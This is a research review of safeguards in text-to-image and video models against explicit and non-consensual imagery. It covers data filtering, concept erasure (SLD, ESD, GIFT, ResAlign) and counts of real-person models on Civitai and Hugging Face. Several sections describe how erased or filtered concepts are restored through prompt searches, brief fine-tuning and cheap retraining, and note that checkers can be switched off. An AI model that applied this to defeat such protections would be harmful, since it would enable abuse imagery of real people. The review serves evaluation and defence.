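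Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most. When unsafe pictures made up the original 1.2% of the training data, they raised the unsafe share of the output by 4.1 percentage points. Nudity accounted for 1.8 of those points, although it made up 28% of the unsafe training pictures. Weapons were more common, at 37.5%, but added only 0.8 points. Filtering probably affects nudity more because a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas it can assemble a humiliating or hateful scene from ordinary parts.

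### Why unsafe pictures remain at zero

Even when a model was trained on no pictures labelled unsafe, 16.6% of its output was unsafe. The labelling may have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers rebuilt the collection with only those that four different classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, all considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs from the web instead of AI-generated pictures raised unsafe output to 23.1%.

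Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid unsafe associations, lowered the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think most of the remainder arises because the image network can combine harmless things into unsafe pictures. This explanation fits their results, though they did not identify the mechanism.

These rates are weak evidence about NCII. They combine all nine categories, and the model was presumably better at generating a threatening man with a kitchen knife than a nude, so the rate for nudity alone must be lower than 16.6%. The researchers tested neither NCII nor CSAM, and they warn against using their figures to draw conclusions about illegal content.

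The researchers also fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output still rose, most of all for the cleanest full-sized model, where it went from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model remained safer than the others, but its lead over the model with 9.6% unsafe training data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general. Since the fine-tuning was not intended to restore explicit content, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a filtered model for better landscapes might also weaken its protection without meaning to.

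### Removing children instead of nudity

To prevent AI-made CSAM, a developer can remove either sexual content or children from the training data, since a model needs both to generate it. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any collection that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their guidance. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues were the first to test whether this works, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025).

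The researchers first tried more than 20 automated methods of detecting children, using pictures and captions. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children, but in a collection of billions it would still miss millions of them.

The team then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design from scratch on collections of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, each with and without filtering. Because testing with CSAM would be illegal and wrong, the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. This likewise requires the model to combine children, which the filter targets, with something that remains in the data. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

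The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts someone needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, this is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n\ge 0.95$$

With the filtered models, 12 attempts were enough for the smaller collection and 9 for the larger. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23%. An automated search for better prompts reduced the numbers to 9 and 7. Filtering made raters much less confident that the pictures showed a child with glasses, and they judged the children to be about seven years older on average than those from unfiltered models. But a dozen attempts take only minutes, so filtering is a weak barrier against a determined person.

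Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining barrier. After brief further training on ordinary pictures of children, the smaller filtered model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the larger one needed no extra attempts. The researchers found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models personalised to a particular child. For this test, they used a few child actors, kept the pictures private and had only members of their own team rate them.

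These results might only reflect an imperfect detector. To imitate a perfect one, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon introduced in November 2022, which could not have been in the model's training data. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 results showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. A model can thus quickly learn a new subject and combine it with things it learned earlier.

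They conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The claim about closed models seems right, but the one about open-weight models may be a little too strong, because a cartoon cat and a pair of glasses are simple to learn, while sexual content involves bodies and poses that the test did not cover. The ability to generate abuse images may be harder or easier to restore, and no one can legally check. The team also did not test removing nudity and keeping children, which would do more for adult victims of NCII.

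*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) is more optimistic and cites research showing that filtered models resist later tampering better. That research concerned language models, where the removed knowledge was technical text, and whether the same holds for pictures is disputed. Kamachee and colleagues admit that the relationship is not yet fully understood for diffusion models, but still consider filtering worthwhile because people have to find or make a fine-tuned version before they can misuse the model. This is an obstacle for someone acting alone on impulse, but only until somebody else uploads a suitable version, which tends to happen fast for popular models.

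### The costs of filtering

Detectors that miss few pictures usually discard many harmless ones. The method Creţu's team chose removed 27% of the smaller collection, although only about 7% of its pictures showed children. Checking every picture also takes a lot of computing time. Labelling the larger collection took eight data-centre graphics processors nine days, and LAION-5B's English part alone has nearly 70 times as many pictures.

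Users often object that a model trained without nudes doesn't learn anatomy and so draws bodies badly. They blamed filtering for the twisted limbs that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced in June 2024, but Stability AI had changed much else by then, so the cause is uncertain. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they removed only 1.2% of the pictures. They also averaged their measures over 30,000 everyday captions, and those averages would barely change if the model drew only shoulders and hips badly.

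Averages can hide such problems, as they did in experiments that removed images of children from the training data. Creţu and colleagues found almost no significant change in general image quality, but when they asked for a "mother", the filtered models produced older women. One filtered model also had trouble generating playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. A similar test for nudity would compare images of dancers, swimmers and people lying down from models trained with and without nudes.

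Developers also have to choose the cut-off before training. If they discover afterward that it was too lenient, they have to train the model again from the start to correct it. Altering the finished model costs a small fraction as much, so they have a strong incentive to do that instead.

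## Experiments with trained models: making them unlearn explicit content

A safeguard built into a model's weights comes with every copy people download. Developers can build one in by filtering the data before training, and researchers have looked for cheaper ways to stop a finished model from producing explicit pictures.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering the picture away

An early method left the weights alone. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed steering each picture away from unwanted content while the program generates it. To the usual two noise estimates, with and without the prompt, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third, based on a list of 20 unwanted terms, which include nudity, violence and vandalism:

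$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z)+s\,\left[\,\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z)-\gamma\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is the half-finished picture, $\epsilon(z)$ is the noise estimate without a prompt, $\epsilon(z,p)$ is the estimate with the prompt $p$, and $s$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The safety correction $\gamma$ comes from the unwanted terms. It is zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the picture towards those terms, so a harmless landscape should change very little.

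To test the method, the team collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that seemed likely to produce inappropriate pictures. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them. The team generated ten pictures from each prompt. SLD's strongest setting reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 9% overall, and from 35% to 6% for the sexual prompts. The share that remained was probably smaller in reality, because the classifiers that judged the pictures wrongly flagged harmless ones at about the same rate.

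SLD also reduced a bias that Asian women later noticed in their Lensa portraits. When Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for pictures of bodies from 50 countries, without mentioning nudity, more than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With SLD, the share fell to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

But SLD is as optional as the safety checker. Hugging Face offers it as a separate version of the image-generation program, so people get it only if they choose it. SLD also relies on the model having learned what nudity looks like, so the team advised against removing all nudity from the training data. That advice may suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it gives home users a model that can draw nudes and a safeguard they can easily leave out. The team's own test of Stable Diffusion 2.0 also gives a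 reason to filter, because SLD worked better with that model, which was trained on filtered data, than with the original.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: changing the weights

The next step was to train the model itself to avoid a concept, without help from the surrounding program. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only the concept's name, such as "nudity", not pictures.

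ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other. The copy in training produces a half-finished picture of the concept, and the frozen copy estimates the noise in it twice, with and without the concept's name. The difference between these estimates is what the name contributes to the picture. Ordinary generation adds this contribution, but ESD trains the new copy to subtract it. The training target is

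$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=u-\eta\,(k-u)$$

Here $u$ is the frozen copy's noise estimate without text (the unconditional prediction), $k$ is its estimate given the concept's name (the conditional prediction), and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

Each estimate is a long list of numbers, and the formula applies to each number separately. Suppose one of them is 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, so the name adds 0.3. With $\eta=1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is as far below the unconditional estimate as the conditional one was above it. With $\eta=3$, the target is 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7. Training reduces the squared difference between the new copy's estimate and this target. It took 1,000 small updates, a tiny fraction of the work of training the model from scratch.

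The effect also depends on which weights are changed. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, mostly affects prompts that name the concept. This version, ESD-x, suits removing a painter's style. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so to remove it the researchers changed the other layers and called the result ESD-u.

The researchers tested ESD-u on Schramowski's prompts, generating one picture for each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the ESD-u version produced 134, or 83% fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417.

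Raising $\eta$, which sets the strength of the erasure, from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. Erasing whole classes of objects was less reliable. After the team erased "church", the model mostly stopped drawing the crosses, but a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, compared with 74% before.

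The remaining 134 pictures are about 2.8% of the 4,703. If every attempt had that chance of showing exposed body parts, someone would need 104 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one such picture, compared with 17 for the original model. This helps people considerably if they don't want nudes and might get one by accident. But someone who does want them could generate 104 pictures in perhaps ten minutes, and many of the test prompts did not even ask for nudity.

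Gandikota and colleagues nevertheless thought that erasure made the weights safe to distribute, writing that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their main experiments tested what the model generated after erasure, but not after further training, so they were poor support for such a broad claim.

### Has the model lost the concept?

When an erased model draws an empty street instead of a dog, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped connecting that ability with the word "dog". In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart. Two members of the team, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also developed ESD.

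The researchers used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to work. A classifier found the erased concept in 1.0% of the pictures made after erasure with ESD-u and 3.6% of those made after erasure with ESD-x. When the researchers ran an automated search for inputs that might bring the concept back, the rates rose to 31.8% for ESD-u and 65.9% for ESD-x, so the models had evidently kept much of their ability to produce it.

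Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to do badly on the concept, held up best in this search. Its rate stayed at 0.6%, but the classifier could recognise unrelated subjects in only 52% of its pictures, compared with 70% for ESD-u. Thorough erasure seems to damage other abilities, and Lu and colleagues found that related concepts are damaged most. None of their 13 concepts was sexual, but for nudity the related concepts would presumably include swimmers, dancers and medical drawings, which many users have good reasons to want.

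With some methods that did well in the search, the model still reproduced the erased concept when the researchers gave it part of the picture to work from. In a few cases, adding some randomness to the generation process was enough to bring the concept back. A developer who tests only with typed prompts will therefore overestimate how much the model has unlearned.

### Erased content returns after harmless training

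People often fine-tune open-weight models, usually for innocent reasons such as adding a new drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning brings back erased content. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the resulting models on pictures that did not show the erased concept.

In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. They call this content "unsafe", but the category did not include nudity. For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that showed what the team had tried to erase:

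| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before fine-tuning | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

ESD's erasure of celebrities almost completely disappeared. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers with a direct calculation instead of training, was much more stable. Its figures for unsafe content are less impressive than they look, because the team chose prompts that were already at least 70% likely to produce an inappropriate picture, and UCE had removed very little of that content, so little could return.

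The celebrity results matter for NCII because erasing names from a model could protect famous people if the erasure lasted. It wouldn't help private individuals, whom the model usually can't draw until somebody fine-tunes it on their photographs.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified diffusion model mathematically. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. If the changes that improve pictures of other people overlap at all with those that would restore the erased person, the model must regain some of its ability to depict that person. Faces have much in common, so an overlap is hard to avoid, and the same is presumably true of clothed and unclothed bodies.

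In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) also found that erased concepts return after fine-tuning, even on general or unrelated material. According to the paper's supplement, their erasure tasks included celebrities and explicit content, and they trained the erased models on ten other concepts in sequence.

Erased subjects do not always return. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) ran a similar test with four erasure methods and two subjects, Van Gogh's style and golf balls. The erased subject stayed erased in four of the eight combinations and returned in three. In the eighth, the erasure had failed from the start. Receler was the only method with which neither subject returned. Golf balls returned fastest after erasure with ESD-u, within the first 100 training pictures.

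In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from which sexual and other harmful content had been erased. Although they used only harmless pictures, some models then produced nearly as much harmful content as before the erasure. The paper also cites earlier work in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures largely restored the erased content. A hobbyist who wants better portraits could therefore undo the protection without noticing and then share the model with thousands of people.

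A developer can at least check for this before release. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety methods, scores a model on safety, how well it follows prompts, picture quality and how well its safety survives harmless fine-tuning. It combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Three hypothetical scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 would give 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7. This seems sensible for a model that people are expected to retrain.

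### Building in resistance to retraining

Several teams have tried to make the removal withstand later retraining. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. One uses harmless pictures to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The other uses unwanted pictures and raises the model's error on them, the reverse of normal training. It also pushes the network's internal signals for those pictures towards random noise, because a model that produces poor images of a concept can still hold useful information about it in its inner layers, from which fine-tuning can quickly recover the concept.

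The researchers tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For explicit content, they used 40 pornographic pictures, some to protect the model and the rest to simulate an attack. They checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps (updates of the model's weights). The model from which ESD had erased explicit content quickly began producing it again, while the one protected with GIFT still produced noise or failed pictures. A rival method, IMMA, also blocked explicit content but left the model much worse at learning harmless subjects.

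GIFT's protection still held at 2,500 steps, the last point at which the researchers showed results, so it might fail soon afterwards or hold for much longer. It was weaker for Van Gogh's style, which it blocked completely only until about step 600. After that, the model could imitate the paintings in the training set but could not apply the style properly to a new subject, such as a cat. Abdalla and colleagues protected against one concept at a time and say that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity.

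Li and colleagues designed ResAlign to deal with ordinary fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks. While erasing harmful content, it estimates how much of that content would return if somebody trained the model further, and penalises the increase. In simplified form, it minimises

$$H(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[H(\theta_{\text{FT}})-H(\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. $H$ measures the harmful ability, $R$ measures how far the model has drifted from the original on harmless prompts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each concern. ESD has nothing like the last term, so its training can end at weights that are safe themselves but lie very close to unsafe ones.

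Calculating every step of every possible fine-tuning would take far too much memory. Li and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning leaves the model fairly close to where it started, and they vary the data and training methods they simulate. They report that ResAlign preserved safety better than earlier methods, even when the new training data included some harmful pictures. Their assumption about fine-tuning is reasonable for a hobbyist who trains briefly, but more doubtful for someone who keeps training until the model produces explicit content again.

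A method from April 2026 hardens models against relearning a subject that has already been erased. Aladawi and colleagues choose subjects that resemble the erased one, identify the directions in which training on them would move the weights, and then continue training while avoiding those directions. For golf balls, choosing subjects that look similar, such as pearls and eggs, helped more than choosing other sports balls. The procedure takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), an earlier attempt to prevent relearning, needs about two hours on more expensive hardware.

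The hardening only just stopped Van Gogh's style from returning. After ESD-u and hardening, a classifier recognised the style in at most 28.6% of the pictures, and the researchers counted anything under 30% as safe. Without hardening, the peak was 71.4%. Golf balls still returned with hardening, though later than without it. These results do not support the paper's statement that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". The team did not test sexual content.

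Attacks are improving as well. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that reverses leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, and proposes a defence in which the model memorises substitutes for the unwanted material.

### The price of 2,500 steps

Training steps are a convenient unit for researchers, but someone who wants to restore explicit content pays in time and money. The cost of renting a processor is roughly

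$$C=\frac{n\,\tau}{3600}\,p$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $\tau$ is the number of seconds per step and $p$ is the hourly price. Suppose a step takes one second and a suitable processor costs a dollar an hour. Both values are invented for illustration. Then 2,500 steps take 42 minutes and cost about 70 cents. Even 100 times as many steps would take less than three days and cost about $70. People with a suitable graphics card at home pay only for electricity.

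Resistance on this scale could still help against someone who acts on impulse, and it would prevent many accidents. To stop a determined person, it would have to last far longer than anyone has shown. Besides time, retraining takes some skill and a collection of pictures, and the result may be poor. As with filtered models, though, other users face none of these obstacles once somebody has uploaded a retrained version.

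### From the laboratory to released models

These experiments also leave out the easier option of using an older model that never had the protection. Protecting a new model therefore makes the most difference when it is clearly better than the unprotected ones.

The tests provide little direct evidence about NCII. Most use stand-ins such as golf balls and painters, and those that cover explicit content measure whether the model can draw nudity in general, not whether it can put a recognisable private person into the picture.

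According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD in its published form doesn't work reliably on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, because that model uses a different noise schedule. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) adapts erasure to flow-matching models, a newer type of generator that learns a path from noise to picture. Results from 2022 models can't show how long erasure lasts in these newer ones.

Gandikota and colleagues publicly released their erased models as research, along with a demonstration. Black Forest Labs, a commercial developer, fine-tunes its FLUX.2 models for safety before release. This is concept erasure in the broad sense, though the technique may have little in common with ESD. Because the weights are public, outside researchers could test how well this protection lasts by training the models on harmless pictures and measuring how much explicit content returns.

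## Counts from the sites that share models

People who retrain a model to generate nudes or one person's face can share the result on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Both sites publish each model's name, description, tags and number of downloads, so researchers can count models of real people without running them.

### Two hosts and their rules

Civitai opened in 2022 and specialises in image and video generators. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, as Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer report in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). Users upload complete models, LoRAs and the pictures they make with them, and can tip each other in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per 1,000. Hugging Face is a general library for AI models. It held more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues examined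 it, including over 50,000 that generate images from text. It also runs the Spaces that AI Forensics later tested.

At the end of 2024, Civitai allowed sexual content but prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context". The rule applied only to what the site displayed, so a model of an actress complied if its sample pictures were modest, regardless of what people made with it after downloading it. Anyone who knew that a model of them existed could ask Civitai to remove it, but they had to find out about it themselves.

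Besides banning sexual content made without consent, Hugging Face had a broader rule against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which Hawkins and colleagues quote. None of the model descriptions they read mentioned consent, so they concluded that every model of an identifiable person probably broke this rule. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* says instead that nothing in the policy explicitly forbids such models. They seem to disagree about whether a model that can generate images of a person already counts as content representing that person, which a host could clarify in its rules.

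Enforcement was weak from the start. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes a 404 Media investigation that year, which found pornographic models on Civitai whose makers had taken training pictures from Reddit without permission, including amateur pictures that people had posted of themselves. Gorwa and Veale also point out that users can combine a model of a celebrity with a pornographic one. If the site allows pornography, a moderator who checks uploads one at a time may find nothing wrong with either model.

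### 34,439 models of "celebrities"

Hawkins and colleagues downloaded the records of every Civitai model with the tag "Celebrity", which almost always meant that the model made photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. For ethical reasons, they generated no pictures themselves. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models with this tag, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each. LoRAs made up 80% of the models. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs.

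Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous. More than 1,100 models had tags referring to Instagram, and several hundred had tags for each of YouTube, Twitch and TikTok. One model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone with that many followers has plenty of photographs online but probably no lawyer or publicist to watch for misuse.

The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts (1,397) had uploaded a single model each, so the other 1,407 had uploaded about 96% of the total. This supports the researchers' suggestion that hosts could achieve a lot by banning repeat uploaders. Money earned on the site doesn't seem to have been the main attraction, since all the models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly 50 cents per account.

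The team labelled by hand 15,349 models from both hosts that had "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. It left out models that few people had downloaded.

| Base model and host | Models examined | Models of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |
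| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

The paper reports a total of 2,083 models of real people, although its table rows add up to 2,081. Of these, 96% depicted women. On Civitai, models of women were downloaded more than 1.4 million times and models of men 24,000 times.

Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped that month and reached nearly 2,400 in December, when 44% of the new Flux LoRAs depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to Flux's better pictures and to cheaper fine-tuning. The timing fits their explanation, and growth in Civitai's audience alone would not explain the rising share of Flux LoRAs that depicted real people.

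The contrast between 35% for Flux and 11% for Stable Diffusion is less reliable. The hand-labelled set contains only models that mention their base model in the name, and it includes fewer than 2,000 of Civitai's models of real people. Uploaders had good reason to advertise that a LoRA worked with Flux, which was new and fashionable. A Stable Diffusion LoRA from 2023 may be named only after the person it depicts, in which case the search missed it.

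### What people post and what they pay for

*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of Civitai and covered 87,000 models and 2 million images. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it found that people who made abusive content often became more prominent on the site. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, covering the two years to December 2024.

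The share of images posted to Civitai that were "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% by the end of 2024. Civitai sorts images into five levels, and Wagner and Cetinic appear to count everything above the mildest as "not safe for work", which would include revealing clothes and light gore. The site assigns the levels using automated classifiers and human review, so a change in either could have contributed to the rise. Posted images are also a small selection. Civitai reported 600 million downloads of images and videos in 2024 alone, about 15 times the number in the two-year collection.

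The researchers ran a sample of about 40,000 pictures through a program that estimates age and gender. It counted six female figures for every male one. The estimated average age was 24 for the women and 31 for the men. The program can misjudge cartoon-like faces, but its errors are unlikely to be large enough to reverse a six-to-one ratio.

Wagner and Cetinic also counted models of real people, using Civitai's "person of interest" flag instead of the "Celebrity" tag. They found 33,804, or 15% of all add-on files. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 at almost the same time with a different marker, which makes both figures more believable.

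Next, they had three language models identify the person from each file's name and tags, and kept a result only if at least two gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group for both sexes. Among women, performers in pornography came second. The method could recognise only people with some public record, so it would have excluded models of private individuals, such as somebody's neighbour.

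The most original part of the study is its analysis of the captions used to train LoRAs. Every training picture needs a caption, and most people leave this to an automatic tagging program. Some LoRA files still contain the captions' words. The researchers examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and, where they could extract captions, found sexual terms in about half. About 5.6% included words that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% included the word "rape". Some of these words may be the tagger's mistakes, because the most popular taggers take their vocabulary from an anime picture forum with many explicit labels. Even so, captions are more direct evidence of what went into a model than public tags, which uploaders choose to advertise it.

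Ghosh and colleagues studied demand more directly by collecting 4,847 "bounties" from Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. In a bounty, a user offers Buzz to whoever best fulfils a request. About 62% were for a LoRA, which the buyer can reuse indefinitely, and 30% were for a finished image. The average payment was between $5 and $6, though some buyers apparently paid more in private.

Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, 289 about women and 31 about men. Of these, 24 were openly sexual. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so anyone who wanted them had a reason to post a tame request. The 24 therefore can't be taken as the number of people who wanted sexual pictures.

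Three buyers said they wanted a model of themselves. In a fourth case, other users questioned whether the request was ethical, and the buyer replied that the woman in the example pictures was their wife. Civitai had no procedure for checking this with her. It put a notice on some bounties saying that only "worksafe" pictures of the person were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the tame requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 openly sexual ones.

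### Which video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models using the same ratio used for Grok, a model's share of explicit results divided by its share of ordinary ones. They searched the six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a separate site that archives Civitai's models. The table lists both shares, explicit first, for the four models they singled out.

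| Model | Mentions on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

Alibaba's Wan is the only one with a ratio above 1 on all three measures. (Its ratio on Reddit is 2.54. The 1.39 in the paper's comparison with Grok seems to be calculated from raw numbers of results instead of shares.) The evidence in the last column is somewhat weaker, because Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai but also 91% of the ordinary ones, so people there were using it for nearly everything. The evidence against HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is weak, since each exceeds 1 on only one of the three measures.

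These figures cover explicit content in general, not NCII specifically. The team assumed that a model's popularity for explicit content is a reasonable guide to its popularity for NCII. They did not search for NCII because doing so would raise legal and ethical problems, and because people mostly make and share it in private. They acknowledge that the measure is flawed because some explicit videos are cartoons, but they saw no sign that any of the ten models specialised in cartoons.

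The assumption works for comparing models only if roughly the same fraction of each model's explicit output shows real people who haven't consented, which may not be true. A model that can animate a photograph is much more useful for abusing a particular person than one that works from text alone, even if people make equal numbers of explicit videos with both. The shares are good evidence of which tools the makers of explicit video prefer, but they don't measure the number of victims.

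### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In December 2023, the cloud company OctoML, whose computers generated images for Civitai, stopped working with the site after 404 Media reported that users were making sexual images of real people and of children, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

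Payment companies had more effect. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content in April 2025, stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people, and made content depicting them harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes. Even so, from 23 May customers could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by credit card, according to the announcement in 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

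That same month, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic note that the announcement dealt mainly with compliance and hardly with ethics. A smaller host, Tensor.Art, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

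The ban could not remove files that people had already downloaded. Users organised a campaign to save the models, and more than 5,000 appeared on Hugging Face, about 15% of the 33,804 that Civitai had hosted in January. 404 Media traced them by comparing Wagner and Cetinic's data with the archive site. If few of the others reappeared on prominent sites, the ban made most of these models much harder to find, but nobody has counted the copies across all sites.

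Hugging Face left some models online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to the reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite, and others were still available after a round of removals. A few of the models depicted celebrities who were minors when the source pictures were taken. The company could have acted faster, since journalists had already identified the files.

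Civitai didn't fully clear its own site either. When Ghosh and colleagues published in January 2026, bounties for real people were still visible, including sexual ones. The next month, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reported, citing MIT Technology Review, that users' responses to such requests were also still available.

### The position in 2026

The most recent count runs to 31 May 2026. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosts with 99 keywords and used a language model to classify the results based on their descriptions. They identified 23,947 models "tailored for harmful services". This very broad category includes anything that at least one of seven hosts prohibits or restricts, such as drawings of copyrighted characters, which account for 38% of the models. About three quarters of the models involve sex or nudity, much of it legal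 and fictional.

Of the models, 935 were for depicting real people. Wang and colleagues used ten keywords for each type of content, not a complete list of tagged models, and they describe their totals as a lower bound. They also counted different versions and copies of a model separately. For these reasons, the figure does not show that the number had fallen from 34,000. Sixteen of the 935 were described as trained on pictures from the social media accounts of a named online content creator.

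Removed models often survive as copies. Of the 8,318 models the team found through the archive site, Civitai had already removed 997 under its rules, but they were still available. The archive mostly keeps lists and links, and volunteers store many of the files on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 files there to just 424 accounts. Of the collections that held these files, 62% had no description and another 18% had a blank one.

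Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who have little to report when a model has no description. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts exchange digital fingerprints of the files they ban. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy even if it has been renamed, so Hugging Face could have blocked many of the models Civitai removed as they were uploaded. Because so few accounts uploaded them, Hugging Face could also review those accounts by hand.

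Stricter rules can also set off a rush to save files. Civitai tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, and the archive added a large batch of Civitai's models the next day. The number of new models on Civitai in the study's category barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts can't show whether the ban on depicting real people worked, because most of the models were pornographic in ways the ban did not address.

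In the same data, only 45 of the 1,141 complete models came with Stable Diffusion's original safety checker, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off.

### Abuse that leaves no public record

Uploaders decide how to describe their models, and Civitai's rules gave them a reason to be discreet. Of its 34,439 "Celebrity" models, only 46 had the tag "nsfw" and 77 the tag "nude", but 4,998 had the tag "sexy" and 2,975 had a tag identifying the person as a performer in pornography. The counts for "nsfw" and "nude" clearly understate how many models were intended for sexual images. The other two could overstate it, since "sexy" may only be a compliment and some people wanted ordinary portraits. Even if a model's maker had no sexual purpose, somebody else can use it for one by combining it with a pornographic model.

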